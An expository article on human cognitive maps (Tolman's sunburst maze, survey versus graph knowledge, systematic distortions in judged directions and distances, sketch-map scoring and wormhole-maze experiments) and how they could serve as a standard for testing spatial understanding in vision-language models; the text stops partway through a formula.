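# Human cognitive maps as a standard for testing spatial understanding in machines

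## What a cognitive map is

A cognitive map is a stored representation of where things are in an environment. A person or animal can use it to judge directions and distances and to find new routes. Psychologists introduced the idea in the 1940s to explain how rats behave in mazes, and later applied it to people finding their way around buildings and towns. More recently, some researchers have proposed testing AI systems, as psychologists test people, on whether they have learned how a place is laid out rather than what it looks like.

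A woman has just moved to a new town. On Monday she walks 300 metres north from her door to a bakery, and back. On Tuesday she walks 400 metres east from her door to a bookshop, and back. On Wednesday she is at the bakery and wants to go to the bookshop. If she remembers only the two walks, she has to go home first, and covers 700 metres. If she remembers where both shops lie relative to her home, she can work out, without ever having walked directly between them, that the bookshop is 400 metres east and 300 metres south of the bakery, which makes it 500 metres away in a straight line, roughly to the south-east.

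Her answer depends on the town's layout, which is the positions of the things in it and the directions, distances and connections between them. The town's appearance, meaning the colours, textures, lighting and viewpoint in any particular image of it, doesn't affect her answer. If the baker repainted the shopfront, her answer would stay the same because the bookshop would still be 500 metres away.

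She can describe its position in two ways. An egocentric description is relative to the observer. When she faces east, the bookshop is ahead of her and to the right; when she faces west, it is behind her and to the left. An allocentric description is relative to the environment, so "400 metres east and 300 metres south of the bakery" holds whichever way she faces and wherever she stands. Jeffery (2024) points out in *The mosaic structure of the mammalian cognitive map* that the senses deliver everything in egocentric form. A brain that holds allocentric knowledge must therefore have some way to convert egocentric information into allocentric form.

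### Tolman's rats

Edward Tolman, a psychologist at Berkeley, popularized the term in his 1948 article "Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men". He was arguing against stimulus-response psychologists, who held that a rat in a maze learns responses, such as turning left at a given corner. Tolman likened their account of the brain to a telephone switchboard, which connects incoming calls to outgoing ones. He thought the brain was more like a map control room, where incoming signals are built into a tentative map of paths and surroundings that determines what the animal does.

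Both accounts predict that a rat will run a familiar route to food, so that behavior cannot decide between them. Two years before the article, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946) acknowledged this problem with their own theory in *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*. If "the rat expects food at this place" means only that a hungry rat will run down the path on which it was trained, the two schools differ only in vocabulary. Tolman and his colleagues therefore changed the definition. Under the new one, a rat expects food at a place if, when the trained path is blocked and several new ones are open, it takes the one that points straight at the food. A learned response gives the rat no reason to take that path, since it has never run there before.

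The apparatus for this test became known as the sunburst maze. In training, 56 rats crossed a round table, went through a walled alley on the far side and followed a raised path that turned left, then right, then right again to a box of food. After each rat had made five complete runs, the experimenters removed the path and the food, blocked the alley and fixed 18 straight paths around the table like rays. Six of these were short for lack of room and did not count. Of the 53 rats that made a choice, 19 (36%) ran the full length of the path that ended four inches from where the entrance to the food box had been. The chance level, the score expected from guessing, was about 8% for each of the 12 full-length paths. Only 9% of the rats chose either of the two paths closest to the old route.

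The only lamp in the room stood just behind the food, so the rats might simply have run towards it. Tolman and colleagues replied that the lamp looked much the same from the paths on either side of the one the rats chose most often, yet only five rats took those paths. They saw the lamp as a landmark that the rats could use to tell where the food had been.

Later experiments mostly failed to replicate the result. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) reviews 47 sunburst experiments from 13 published studies, including the original. Subjects chose the shortcut more often than chance in only 17% of the experiments. In 32% they preferred a path next to the blocked one, and in 26% they showed no preference. The lamp is a poor explanation for the original result, at least for rats, because they rarely headed for a light in the follow-up studies, though people in virtual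 versions of the maze sometimes did. The review also considers the breed of rat, earlier training, scoring and possible smells, but none of them explains the 1946 figures. It adds that a maze that looks new on the day of the test may prompt a rat to explore, whatever the rat knows.

That seriously weakens the most famous evidence for cognitive maps. It weakens the idea itself much less, which Duvelle and Grieves think other behavioural and neural findings support, and it leaves the reasoning behind the test intact. A new shortcut is still better evidence than a practised route, provided that the experimenter has ruled out simpler explanations. The animal may have used the path before, or it may be heading towards something it can detect at the goal. It may also keep a running tally of its own movements, which would give it the direct line to one place without any wider knowledge of the layout.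 A recent experiment comes close to the case of the two shops. *Shortcutting from self-motion signals reveals a cognitive map in mice*, by Xu, Girardi-Schappo and colleagues, reports that mice trained to find food at two separate sites took an unrehearsed shortcut from one to the other. A tally of movements gives the way back to the start, but to get from one site to the other the mouse has to combine two remembered positions, as the woman at the bakery does.

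### Landmark, route and survey knowledge

A person can know a town well in one respect and badly in another. The usual division of this knowledge into three kinds goes back to a 1975 chapter by the psychologists Siegel and White. Landmark knowledge is knowing what distinctive things look like, and perhaps what they are called, without knowing where they are relative to one another. Route knowledge is knowing a place as a sequence of landmarks and turns, such as passing the bakery and then turning right at the church. Survey knowledge is map-like knowledge of the directions and distances between places, including places one has never travelled between directly. The woman needs survey knowledge to head south-east from the bakery.

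Siegel and White thought that people acquire landmark, route and survey knowledge in a strict order (Burte and Montello, 2017, *How sense-of-direction and learning intentionality relate to spatial knowledge acquisition*). In their account, people first learn landmarks, then the routes that connect them, and form a survey of the whole only after they have learned enough routes and begun to attach distances to them. Montello proposed instead that people begin to acquire all three within minutes of arriving, and that this knowledge then becomes more accurate. Most people who have walked around an unfamiliar city for half an hour can retrace some of their steps and also point, though inaccurately, towards a few of the things they passed.

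Kim and Bock (2020) tested the two accounts in *Acquisition of landmark, route, and survey knowledge in a wayfinding task* by having 60 young adults walk the same three routes through a virtual city ten times. Scores for landmark, route and survey knowledge all rose from the first round onwards. This favours Montello's account, though perhaps only for people who learn a place by walking through it rather than from a map.

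Their method is as useful here as their result. To test landmark knowledge, they showed walkers pictures of street corners, taken from the angle at which the walkers had just seen them, and asked how familiar each one was. To test survey knowledge, they asked them to draw a line from one destination towards another, where guessing gives an average error of 90 degrees. A good memory for pictures is enough to recognise the corners, but it helps little with drawing the lines, because no single view along the way shows the direction between the destinations.

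### One coordinate system, or a graph

Full survey knowledge requires every place to have a position in a single coordinate system. Researchers dispute whether people's knowledge is organized this way. The main alternative is a cognitive graph, which is a network of remembered places and connecting paths with no shared coordinate system.

Four places are enough to show the difference. Suppose the woman has since found a park, 400 metres east of the bakery and 300 metres north of the bookshop. Her home, the bakery, the park and the bookshop form the corners of a rectangle, with streets along its sides and open ground in the middle. A map with one coordinate system gives each place a pair of numbers, in metres east and north of her home: home (0, 0), bakery (0, 300), bookshop (400, 0), park (400, 300). These pairs determine all six distances between the places, including the two diagonals,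 so the distances must be consistent with one another.

The simplest graph records only which pairs of places a street connects, but even that is more than a list of routes. If roadworks close the street from home to the bakery, she can go by the bookshop and the park instead, though she has never walked those streets in that order. But the graph gives her no basis for choosing between the two ways from the bakery to the bookshop, one by her home and one by the park, because each consists of two streets.

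Chrastil and Warren (2014), in *From Cognitive Maps to Cognitive Graphs*, describe a richer version, the labelled graph, which adds rough local distances and angles to the links and does not require them to agree overall. Suppose she remembers all four corners as right angles and three of the streets at their true length, but thinks the street from the park to the bookshop is 200 metres when it is 300. She will now prefer to walk from the bakery to the bookshop by way of the park, because she thinks that route is 600 metres and the route past her home is 700, although both are 700. She will estimate the straight-line distance from the bakery to the bookshop as 500 metres if she reasons by way of her home, but about 450 if she reasons by way of the park. Nobody could draw the four streets on a flat sheet of paper as she remembers them, because a figure with four right angles must have opposite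 sides of equal length. A graph can still hold these distances and angles because it has no common frame in which they would have to fit together.

The forms of knowledge are nested, so someone with full survey knowledge can work out the graph and any route in it, but someone who knows only a route cannot work out the rest. Chrastil and Warren note that "cognitive map" commonly means the version with one coordinate system, but they think people mostly rely on a labelled graph. In the broader sense given at the start, a graph is also a cognitive map, because a person can use it to find routes they have never travelled.

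### What the word "map" commits one to

Researchers now say that a system has a cognitive map if its states correspond to the layout of a place in such a way that operations on those states give correct conclusions about the place, such as the shortest way from one point to another. The four pairs of numbers above meet this condition because subtracting one pair from another gives the way between two shops, even though the numbers look nothing like a town. In brains, the correspondence may lie in patterns of activity across many cells, including place cells, which fire when an animal is at a particular spot. Tolman encouraged a more literal picture, of a small plan in the head, when he wrote that "something like a field map of the environment" forms in the rat's brain. Jeffery considers the phrase unfortunate because it suggests a flat sheet, which does not match what is known of brain anatomy.

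It is uncertain how much of this Tolman had in mind. Delmore (2024), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that his map was a metaphor for the causes of behaviour and that he never meant an inner representation with the properties of a map. On this reading, the modern sense dates from the 1970s, when the neuroscientists John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel proposed that the map exists in the brain and said that Tolman did not seem to have intended this. Delmore also observes that Tolman hardly used the term again, and that he ended the 1948 article by applying it to war and racism, which do not involve navigation. The words "in the rat's brain" count somewhat against this interpretation, but not decisively, because the article is full of figures of speech.

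The functional definition, which does not require a brain, matters more for testing than the historical question. To say that someone has a cognitive map is to hypothesise about what they can do with their stored knowledge. Researchers can test this by asking for directions, distances and routes that the person could not simply have memorised.

### What a machine could be compared with

Many of these machines are vision-language models, which are neural networks trained on very large collections of images and text. They take both as input and answer in text. A tester can show such a model photographs from a walk through a building and ask which way the kitchen is from the front door.

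A machine's performance can be measured against three standards. The first is an image of the town, such as a photograph taken from the bakery door at noon. A machine does well by this standard if it recognises the photograph or produces a picture that closely resembles it. The second is the town's true layout, in which the bookshop is 500 metres from the bakery. The third is people's own representation of the town, which may be a graph with no common frame of reference, and in which one street is 100 metres too short.

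These do not always occur together. A machine might reproduce the view from the bakery door down to the paving stones but be unable to locate the bookshop. Another might answer "500 metres" every time, using a table of coordinates unlike anything in the woman's memory. A third might answer "about 450", making the same error she makes when she reasons by way of the park. People who call a machine's spatial understanding "human-aligned" could mean that it is as accurate as people are, that it organises its knowledge as they do, or that it makes their mistakes. The machine that always answers "500 metres" is at least as accurate as the woman, but its accuracy counts against it if the standard is shared mistakes.

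## What people's judgements and drawings reveal

Nobody can inspect a person's stored map directly, so experimenters compare people's drawings and their estimates of direction and distance with the real place. Many people make the same errors. Fading memory alone would scatter their answers around the truth, so psychologists treat these shared errors as clues to how people organise what they know.

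### Working out a direction from a region

Reno, Nevada, lies west of San Diego because the California coast slants so far east on its way south, but most people think Reno lies to the east. Stevens and Coupe (1978), in *Distortions in judged spatial relations*, found this error when they asked students in San Diego to draw the direction from one city to the other. They proposed that people store the direction between two places only when both belong to the same larger unit, such as a state. For cities in different states, people would infer the direction from the states' relative positions. Because California is mostly west of Nevada, they would conclude that San Diego is west of Reno.

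Inferring the direction between two cities from the direction between their states gives the right answer for most pairs, and it saves memory. Twenty cities, ten in each of two states, form 190 pairs, but someone who stores only the directions within each state and one direction between the states needs to remember 91. Stevens and Coupe also found the error this inference can cause when people had just learned invented maps, so poor knowledge of American geography cannot be the whole explanation.

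People seem to use the same shortcut when their answers are correct. *Distortions in Cognitive Maps* (Tversky, 1992) describes an experiment in which Maki timed people as they checked statements about which of two cities in North Dakota and Minnesota was further east or west. When both cities were in the same state, people took longer the closer together the cities were. When the cities were in different states, people answered quickly whatever the distance, as they would if they were comparing the states instead of the cities.

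### Straightened continents and streets

Tversky (1981), in *Distortions in Memory for Maps*, earlier described two other errors, which she traced to how people group and orient shapes when they look at them. In rotation, people remember a tilted thing as more nearly parallel to an axis of its surroundings, such as north–south on a map. In alignment, they remember two neighbouring things as better lined up with each other than they are.

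Tversky asked Stanford students to draw an arrow from one city towards another inside a circle with north marked on it. Rome is north of Philadelphia, but 78% of those who judged that pair put it to the south, as if Europe were level with the United States. Lima is east of Miami, but 86% put it to the west. Tversky used cities around San Francisco Bay to test whether people mentally rotate the bay to run north-south. It runs from north-west to south-east, so Berkeley, on the eastern shore, is west of Palo Alto, on the western shore. Of the students asked, 72% put Berkeley to the east, where it would be if the bay ran due north. Tversky chose all these pairs because mentally lining up landmasses or rotating them would give the wrong answer, so the percentages show how strong these errors are but are weak evidence of how often people misjudge directions in general.

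The errors also appear when people don't draw arrows. Tversky showed 115 students two maps of the Americas, one correct and one with the two continents more closely aligned, and 65% chose the altered one. She asked another 60 to place a cut-out of South America in a frame, and 75% placed it more upright than it is. Glicksohn (1994), in *Rotation, orientation and cognitive mapping*, predicted a rotation of 15 degrees in judgements about Israeli cities and found it in two experiments.

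People also straighten the layout of places they use daily. Tversky collected 45 usable student sketches of the roads around Stanford. Every student drew the main road into the university meeting a neighbouring road at a right angle, though the real angle is 60 degrees, and 35 did the same with a crossing of 115 degrees. They were probably not recalling a printed map. Maps sold locally had north at the top or towards the lower right, but 31 students drew north to the left, with the university, where they were sitting, at the bottom of the page.

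In another experiment, Tversky found that warning students about these errors made almost no difference. Students studied meaningless shapes for 15 seconds each and then placed cut-outs of them in empty frames. Scores ran from +4 to −4, with negative scores for shapes that a student had straightened or lined up. One group was told about both errors and asked to avoid them, and it averaged −1.97. Another group saw the same shapes without the warning and averaged −2.05.

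### Distances that change with borders and starting points

Judgements of distance show similar effects. Tversky describes a study by Hirtle and Jonides in Ann Arbor, Michigan, which found that people sorted the town's landmarks into groups, such as university buildings and shops. They judged distances between groups as longer than equal distances within a group. People formed the groups partly by what the buildings were for, so the effect doesn't require a physical barrier such as a river or wall.

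Political borders may work in the same way, more strongly for people who dislike what lies beyond them. Carbon and Hesslinger (2013), in *Attitudes and cognitive distances*, cite earlier research by Carbon and Leder on distances within Germany. People who opposed reunification in 1990 overestimated distances across the former border, but not distances on either side of it. In their own study, Carbon and Hesslinger asked 92 people at a German university to estimate the distances between 13 cities, a few weeks after Barack Obama became president of the United States. Those who viewed him favourably put European and American cities about 1,340 km closer together than those who did not, but the two groups did not differ significantly on distances within either continent. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the statistical test treats the 36 pairs of cities as its sample, rather than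 the people, so a few participants with extreme guesses could account for much of the difference.

People's estimates of the distance between two places can depend on the direction they are asked about. Tversky also describes a study on the campus of Arizona State University in which students judged an ordinary building to be closer to a well-known landmark than the landmark was to the building. No map could show both estimates, because the distance between two points on a map is the same in both directions. Tversky suspects that the difference would disappear if one person answered both questions together. Carbon and Hesslinger's participants estimated every distance in both directions, and the two sets of estimates agreed almost perfectly. But all the cities in their study were famous, so it did not test distances between a landmark and an ordinary place.

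Distance estimates also depend on where people imagine themselves to be. Holyoak and Mah asked people in Ann Arbor to estimate distances between cities on a line from San Francisco to New York. Those who imagined themselves on the west coast exaggerated the distances between western cities relative to eastern ones, and those who imagined themselves on the east coast did the opposite. Imagining a coast can hardly have changed what these people had learned about their country over many years, so at least this error must arise while people are answering.

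### Three crosses in a box

Putting a spatial memory into words can distort it. In *Distortions in Spatial Mental Representation Affect Sketch Maps in Young Adults*, Lopez and Bosco (2022) therefore looked for the familiar errors in a task that needs neither words nor numbers. They gave 260 Italian students an empty box of about 11 by 12 cm and asked them to mark London, Paris and Amsterdam with crosses, in the right proportions.

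London is roughly 340 km from Paris and 360 km from Amsterdam in a straight line, and Paris and Amsterdam are about 430 km apart. Only the two routes from London cross the sea. The students drew these crossings too long relative to the distance over land. On a ranking from shortest (1) to longest (3), each crossing averaged 2.2, while Paris to Amsterdam, actually the longest, averaged 1.6.

Lopez and Bosco attribute this to the sea, but the way they measured distance could also explain it. They added the horizontal gap between two crosses to the vertical gap, so two crosses 5 cm apart score 5 if one is directly above the other, but 7 if they are 3 cm apart horizontally and 4 cm apart vertically. The students also strongly tended to line up Paris with Amsterdam, which alone would lower the score for this pair.

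In the second experiment, 200 students drew the positions of three landmarks on their own campus. They tended to draw the longest distance between the two landmarks with the most turns on the walk between them. Other researchers have found that people overestimate routes with many turns, but here the route with the most turns really was the longest, so ranking the drawn distances cannot show whether the students exaggerated it. The experiments are better evidence that people line places up even when they answer without words.

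### What survives when people redraw a figure

In four recent experiments, psychologists had adults and children draw simple letter-like figures from memory to see which properties of a figure people keep. They counted holes (closed loops), T-junctions (where one line ends against the side of another) and L-junctions (where two lines meet at a corner). If the lines were corridors, a T-junction would offer a choice of routes, while an L-junction would be only a bend. A cognitive graph therefore has to include T-junctions but can leave out L-junctions.

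In the first experiment, 50 adults saw each of ten figures for five seconds, waited another five and then drew it. None of the figures contained a right angle, but participants drew 72% of the angles closer to 90 degrees than they had been, and the average shift was 12 degrees. They reproduced the right number of T-junctions in 75% of drawings and the right number of L-junctions in 66%. They omitted holes less than 1% of the time. The second experiment tested lengths, using figures with three lines, each twice as long as the next. In the drawings this ratio averaged 1.89 instead of 2.0, so participants had made the lengths slightly more similar.

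The third experiment magnified these small shifts by passing figures along chains of ten people, each of whom redrew the previous person's drawing from memory. By the end, the angles had moved an average of 17 degrees closer to a right angle, and length ratios that started at 2:1 had fallen to 1.38:1. Over each chain, people added or removed about two L-junctions but only one T-junction. Even so, only 46% of the final drawings had the original number of T-junctions, compared with 36% for L-junctions, and that difference could be due to chance. In the fourth experiment, 126 children aged five to eight made much the same errors as the adults. They drew 77% of the angles closer to 90 degrees and also kept T-junctions better than L-junctions.

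The drift towards right angles found with small displays seems to hold for towns and buildings as well, since Tversky's students straightened the roads they used every day. But other results from small displays may not. When people reproduce the position of a dot inside a circle, they move dots near the vertical or horizontal axis away from it, which is the opposite of what Tversky found with cities. Memory also depends on what people take a figure to be. Tversky and Schiano (1997), in *Distortions in Visual Memory*, discuss their earlier finding that people misremember the same line differently depending on whether they think it belongs to a map or a graph.

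People see a letter-like figure all at once and from above, but they learn a town over many walks, and the order of those walks can show in what they draw. In *Remembering routes*, Quesnot and Guelton (2025) tracked 118 people as they explored a district north of Paris and then filmed them drawing it. Those who had explored alone and without a map drew the places in the order in which they had visited them. This tendency was weaker among people who had used a map on a phone, and absent among those who had explored as a group. It is less clear that people remember the junctions in towns as they do those in figures, because people who sketch a town leave out whole streets, including their junctions.

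### Scoring a drawn map

Measuring angles or ranking distances captures one kind of error at a time. To compare a whole drawing with a map of the town, researchers can use bidimensional regression, developed by the geographer Waldo Tobler. It shifts, rotates and resizes the real map to fit the drawing as closely as possible, then measures the remaining differences. The drawing's size, position on the sheet and orientation therefore don't count as errors.

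Suppose the woman who has moved to a new town draws her home, the bakery, the bookshop and the park. Like most of Tversky's students, she puts north to the left. The four places form a rectangle 400 metres by 300 metres, but she draws a square with 5 cm sides.

| Landmark | Real position (metres east, north) | Drawn position (cm right, up) | Fitted position (cm right, up) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | (0, 0) | (8, 3) | (7.6, 2.7) |
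| Bakery | (0, 300) | (3, 3) | (3.4, 2.7) |
| Bookshop | (400, 0) | (8, 8) | (7.6, 8.3) |
| Park | (400, 300) | (3, 8) | (3.4, 8.3) |

The fitted position of a landmark at (x, y) in the real town is:

right = a + s(x cos θ − y sin θ)

up = b + s(x sin θ + y cos θ)

Here a and b are the shift, θ is the anticlockwise rotation and s is the scale. The method uses the four values that minimise the sum of the squared distances between drawn and fitted positions.

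To find the rotation and scale, measure each map from its own centre, which is (200, 150) in the town and (5.5, 5.5) on the paper. Home is then at (−200, −150) in the town and (2.5, −2.5) on the paper. Call the first pair (x, y) and the second (u, v), and add up three quantities over the four landmarks:

- x² + y² comes to 250,000
- xu + yv comes to 0
- xv − yu comes to 3,500

Dividing the second and third totals by the first gives s cos θ = 0 and s sin θ = 0.014. The rotation is therefore 90 degrees anticlockwise, and the scale is 1.4 cm per 100 metres. The shift that aligns the two centres is a = 7.6 and b = 2.7.

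Each drawn landmark is 0.4 cm sideways and 0.3 cm vertically from its fitted position, a straight-line distance of 0.5 cm, or about 36 metres in the town. The squares of these four distances add up to 1, and the squared distances of the drawn landmarks from their own centre add up to 50. The fit therefore leaves 1/50 of the variance unexplained, so r², the share explained, is 0.98. The distortion index is 100 × √(1 − r²), or 14.1. The index ranges from 0 for a perfect drawing to 100 for one that bears no relation to the town.

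Her drawing turned an oblong into a square, yet its r² is still 0.98. The index makes the error more apparent, but it does not show what kind of mistake she made. If a friend exaggerates the oblong instead, drawing it 6.2 cm long and 3.4 cm wide, the friend gets the same scale, r² and index for the opposite error. The index misses some errors entirely. If someone rotates a whole map towards the upright, as Tversky's students did with South America, the fitted angle accounts for the rotation and the index stays at 0. A machine could therefore match people's average score exactly without making any of their mistakes.

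### A collage of pieces, or mistakes in answering

Tversky, in *Cognitive Maps, Cognitive Collages, and Spatial Mental Models*, argues that "collage" is often a better metaphor than "map" for what people know about places they know only in part. In her view, people collect separate pieces of knowledge about a place, such as memories of journeys, maps they have seen, directions someone gave them and plain facts. When a question comes up, they retrieve some of these pieces, but perhaps not all the relevant ones. Each piece may be distorted in its own way, and different distortions can bias the same judgement in opposite directions, so the pieces may not fit together into a single consistent map. A collage, like a labelled graph, has no common frame of reference, but unlike the graph it can include information that is not spatial.

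Tversky does not think all spatial knowledge is like this. She and Taylor had people read descriptions of places such as a small town and a zoo, written either as a walk through the place or as a view from above. The readers then drew maps with almost no errors. They also judged new statements about the place equally quickly and accurately from either point of view. She concludes that people can hold one coherent model of a simple or familiar place, in which the coarse relations are right, though the exact distances may not be.

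Friedman and Brown (2000), in *Reasoning About Geography*, accept that people draw on many kinds of knowledge, but argue that most mistakes about world geography come from sensible reasoning with incomplete facts, and few from a distorted picture in memory. Someone guessing the latitude of Athens may recall that Greece is warm and that warm countries tend to be near the equator, and answer 15 degrees north, when the correct figure is 38. Both beliefs are reasonable, and the guess does not rely on a map of any kind. The same reasoning would put Rome, which has mild winters, south of Philadelphia, though it is farther north. To test the idea, Friedman and Brown asked people for the latitudes and longitudes of single cities, told them the true positions of a few, and looked at which of their other estimates changed.

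Their account works well for cities and continents, about which people know a great deal besides position, but less well for meaningless shapes, about which they have no such knowledge. In Tversky's experiment with cut-outs, one group fixed the shapes in place while looking at the originals. Their straightening averaged −0.62, compared with −1.96 for a group who placed the same shapes from memory. So roughly a third of the straightening appeared with no memory involved, and the rest had to be explained by what people had stored or how they retrieved it.

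Guelton (2023), in *Mental maps*, attributes the distortions in sketch maps both to memory and to the simplifications people make as they draw. One of his films shows a woman mapping a Paris neighbourhood after an hour's walk. She first draws a route with a few landmarks inside a given outline, then turns the sheet over and arranges about fifteen coloured symbols in a quite different composition. A researcher who saw only one of the two drawings might have taken it for her cognitive map.

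Tversky (1992) concedes that behaviour alone rarely shows whether an error lies in the stored knowledge or in its use. Testing the same people on the same place in two ways can help narrow this down. Tversky had done this in 1981 with 24 students who studied invented maps for a minute each. On a scale from +4 to −4, they averaged −1.46 when they judged directions one pair at a time and −1.08 when they sketched the whole map. These scores show that they straightened the maps in both tasks. The error was smaller in the sketches, probably because placing four towns on one sheet forces a student to make all six directions between them agree. The size of the error therefore depends partly on the task, so a researcher testing whether a language model makes human errors has to give it the same task that people did.

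## Learning and navigation experiments

Someone who thinks Reno lies east of San Diego has learned about the two cities from maps, journeys and weather reports, and nobody recorded how much came from each. Experimenters who control how people learn a place can ask more precise questions, such as whether people come to know it as if they had seen it from above. They can also ask whether people hold one consistent map of it or a cognitive graph, whose distances and angles need not agree with each other.

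### Studying a plan or walking the corridors

Thorndyke and Hayes-Roth (1980), in *Differences in Spatial Knowledge Acquired from Maps and Navigation*, compared people who learned a building from a map with people who learned it by working there. They expected the map group to remember a mental image of the map that they could scan and measure much as they would the original. They expected the people who worked there to remember their routes, including roughly how long each leg was and how sharply they turned. To judge anything else, these people would have to imagine the walk and do some informal geometry.

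If the woman from the earlier examples had learned her town from a map, she could judge the straight-line distance from the bakery to the bookshop at a glance, but she would have to measure two streets and add them to get the walking distance past her home. She actually learned the town by walking, so she remembers how long the two streets are and only has to add them. The straight-line distance is harder for her because she must also account for the angle between the streets.

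Thorndyke and Hayes-Roth compared people who had learned a building from a map with people who had learned it by walking through it. After moderate exposure, the map learners were better at judging straight-line distances and the positions of places relative to one another, while the walkers were better at judging walking distances. The walkers were also better at working out where unseen places were from where they stood, even though this is a kind of survey knowledge. To do this, a map learner has to convert a view from above into a direction at ground level.

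After long experience of the building, people who had learned it by walking caught up with map learners on the judgements where map learners had done better. Thorndyke and Hayes-Roth suggest that the building becomes "translucent" in memory, so that people can imagine looking straight through the walls at a place they have only reached by corridor. On this account, walking eventually gives people survey knowledge, but they still imagine the building from within.

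Readers depend less on the perspective from which they learned. *Spatial Mental Models Derived from Survey and Route Descriptions* (Taylor and Tversky, 1992) found that people who read about a place, either as a walk or as a view from above, could judge new statements about it equally well from either perspective. They did better on sentences taken word for word from the text, so they also remembered some of the wording. Another group, who studied maps, performed about as well as the readers.

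These findings conflict less than they seem to. Taylor and Tversky wrote texts that gave every landmark a definite position, and most of their statements concerned coarse relations, such as which building is across the street from the park. Thorndyke and Hayes-Roth asked people to judge distances and directions in a real building. How people learn a place may have little effect on whether they know that the shop is north of the park, but more effect on how well they can judge the distance between the two.

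### Which way up the map is

Someone walking south with a north-up map must rotate it, physically or mentally, before left on the map matches left on the street. If a remembered layout also has a preferred orientation, people should do better facing one way than another.

Frankenstein and colleagues (2012) showed residents of Tübingen, Germany, a virtual model of their town and asked them to point to familiar places that were out of sight. The residents pointed most accurately when facing north. They were probably drawing on a map they remembered, since printed maps usually have north at the top and nothing about walking around a town favours that direction.

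People who learn a place on foot have preferred orientations too. *Different Types of Survey-Based Environmental Representations* (Kozhevnikov and Puri, 2023) describes an experiment in which Waller, Montello and colleagues led people along a path and later asked them to point to places on it. They did better when they imagined facing the way they had faced during the walk. In an experiment by Sholl, summarised by Taylor and Tversky, people who had learned a place by walking could more easily recall locations that lay in the direction they imagined facing, while people who had learned it from a map could recall all locations equally easily.

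Wang and Spelke disoriented people before asking them to point to targets, and the angles between the targets became less accurate. Someone with a lasting map of the place who turned round with closed eyes and misjudged which way they were facing by 50 degrees should point 50 degrees off for every target, which would leave those angles as accurate as before. This suggests that people had been keeping track of where each target was relative to their own bodies, and lost track of the targets separately.

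Kozhevnikov and Puri argue that some people have good survey knowledge in egocentric form. They led students along a route through four university buildings, had them sketch it, and grouped them by their sketches. Some students drew a plan from above. Others drew a series of segments, each from the walker's point of view, which together gave the right layout. The rest drew only the sequence of the route. Spinning for 45 seconds made pointing worse only for the students who had drawn accurate layouts from the walker's point of view. In a second experiment, a competing spatial memory task impaired only those who had drawn plans from above. If egocentric survey knowledge were a poorer version of the allocentric kind, the people who had it should have done worse under both conditions.

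A preferred orientation alone is weaker evidence for this view. A street plan with north at the top is awkward to use when facing south, but it is still allocentric because it describes places relative to the town. The Tübingen residents could have remembered such a plan. The effects of disorientation are harder to explain this way, because turning someone round should not change the angles in a stored plan. People seem to have an overhead view in memory mainly for places they have studied from above.

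### A maze with wormholes

It is harder to test whether people's knowledge forms one consistent map, because a rough map and a rough graph can lead to similar mistakes in an ordinary building. Chrastil and Warren first showed that people learn more than routes. Their participants explored a virtual hedge maze for ten minutes, then had to walk from one object to another by the shortest route, sometimes with a barrier in the corridor. They reached the right object on 53% of trials without a barrier and 60% of trials with one, where chance was 12.5%. On 90% of successful detours, they took a route they had not walked while exploring. They also tended to take the shortest route even when a longer one passed the same number of junctions. They must therefore have known how the corridors connected and roughly how long they were, but either a labelled graph or a map with one coordinate system would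 provide that information.

Warren, Rothman and colleagues, in *Wormholes in virtual space*, separated the two by building a maze that no consistent flat map can represent. People walked around a laboratory in headsets that showed a hedge maze with a home position, eight objects and three paintings. The experimenters hid "wormholes" in two corridors. When a walker crossed an invisible line, the computer rotated the maze by 90 degrees and moved the walker to another corridor with an identical view, so the walker carried on without seeing any change.

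In a simplified layout, the cactus stands 4 metres north of home and the bookcase 4 metres east of home. A person who has walked from home to each of them could work out that the cactus is north-west of the bookcase. But a corridor leads north from the bookcase through a wormhole and reaches the cactus after 2 metres. Judging by the walker's own movements along this corridor, the cactus is 2 metres north of the bookcase, about 4.5 metres from the position implied by the walks from home.

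Participants explored the maze for eight minutes, passing through each wormhole between five and six times on average. They then practised walking from home to each object along corridors without wormholes, which gave them the information for a consistent map. In the test, they walked from home to one object, and the maze disappeared, leaving only bare ground. They had to turn towards where they remembered another object to be and walk straight there. The experimenters measured each participant's direction over the first metre.

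In the simplified layout, someone who formed a consistent map from the practice walks should leave the bookcase heading north-west. Someone who remembers only which places are connected has no basis for choosing a direction. Someone with a labelled graph can add up the lengths and turns along the shortest known route, which goes through the wormhole, and should head due north, an error of 45 degrees. The graph would also cause a 45-degree error in the real maze.

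Ten people who had learned the wormhole maze were off by an average of 37 degrees in the direction the wormhole would suggest, compared with 4 degrees for ten people who had learned an ordinary version of the maze. In a second experiment, 11 people in the wormhole maze were off by 42 degrees.

Shortcuts in opposite directions show the contradiction most clearly. On any flat map, the direction from the cactus to the bookcase is opposite to the direction from the bookcase to the cactus. In the simplified layout, someone who relies on the wormhole heads north from the bookcase but east from the cactus, which is 90 degrees short of opposite. The actual discrepancy averaged 75 degrees in the first experiment and 86 in the second. Yet participants always found their starting object when they walked to it from home.

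| | One consistent map from the practice walks | Connections only | Labelled graph | What Warren and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning the wormhole maze | Harder than the ordinary maze | No harder | No harder | No significant difference |
| Choice of route | Shorter one | No preference | Shorter one | Shorter one |
| Shortcut error towards the wormhole | 0° | No consistent direction | 45° | 37° and 42° |
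| Discrepancy between opposite shortcuts | 0° | No consistent value | 90° | 75° and 86° |

The second experiment also tested whether people misplaced objects relative to neighbouring ones. From one starting point, each person took shortcuts to an object near a wormhole exit and to the objects on either side of it. In 66% of cases, they put the object near the wormhole on the wrong side of a neighbour. Warren and colleagues argue that a continuous map, however stretched, could not produce such reversals.

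Only one participant noticed anything odd about the maze. Warren and colleagues think this is because people restart their running tally of movements when they recognise a landmark. A walker who sees the cactus again does not check whether it is where it was last time. When asked to draw the maze, participants also produced ordinary-looking plans without crossing paths, although any flat drawing of this maze must have them. The drawings alone would not have shown the contradictions in the shortcuts.

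### Fitting a flat map to the same shortcuts

Baumann and Mallot (2023), in *Metric information in cognitive maps*, argued that a single flat map could explain the same data. Warren and colleagues had rejected a distorted map on the grounds that it would have to give each object one position in the laboratory. Baumann and Mallot replied that it only has to give each object one position on the map, which may be far from the object's actual position in the laboratory.

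They began with a labelled graph, with a point at each corner of the maze and labels for the distances and turns that a walker would experience, including those through the wormholes. A computer then placed the points on a flat sheet so that they agreed with the labels as closely as possible. For any three places that someone could visit in a row, let d₁ and d₂ be the labelled distances and α the turn at the middle place. If p is the step from the first place to the second on the sheet and q the step from the second to the third, the misfit is:

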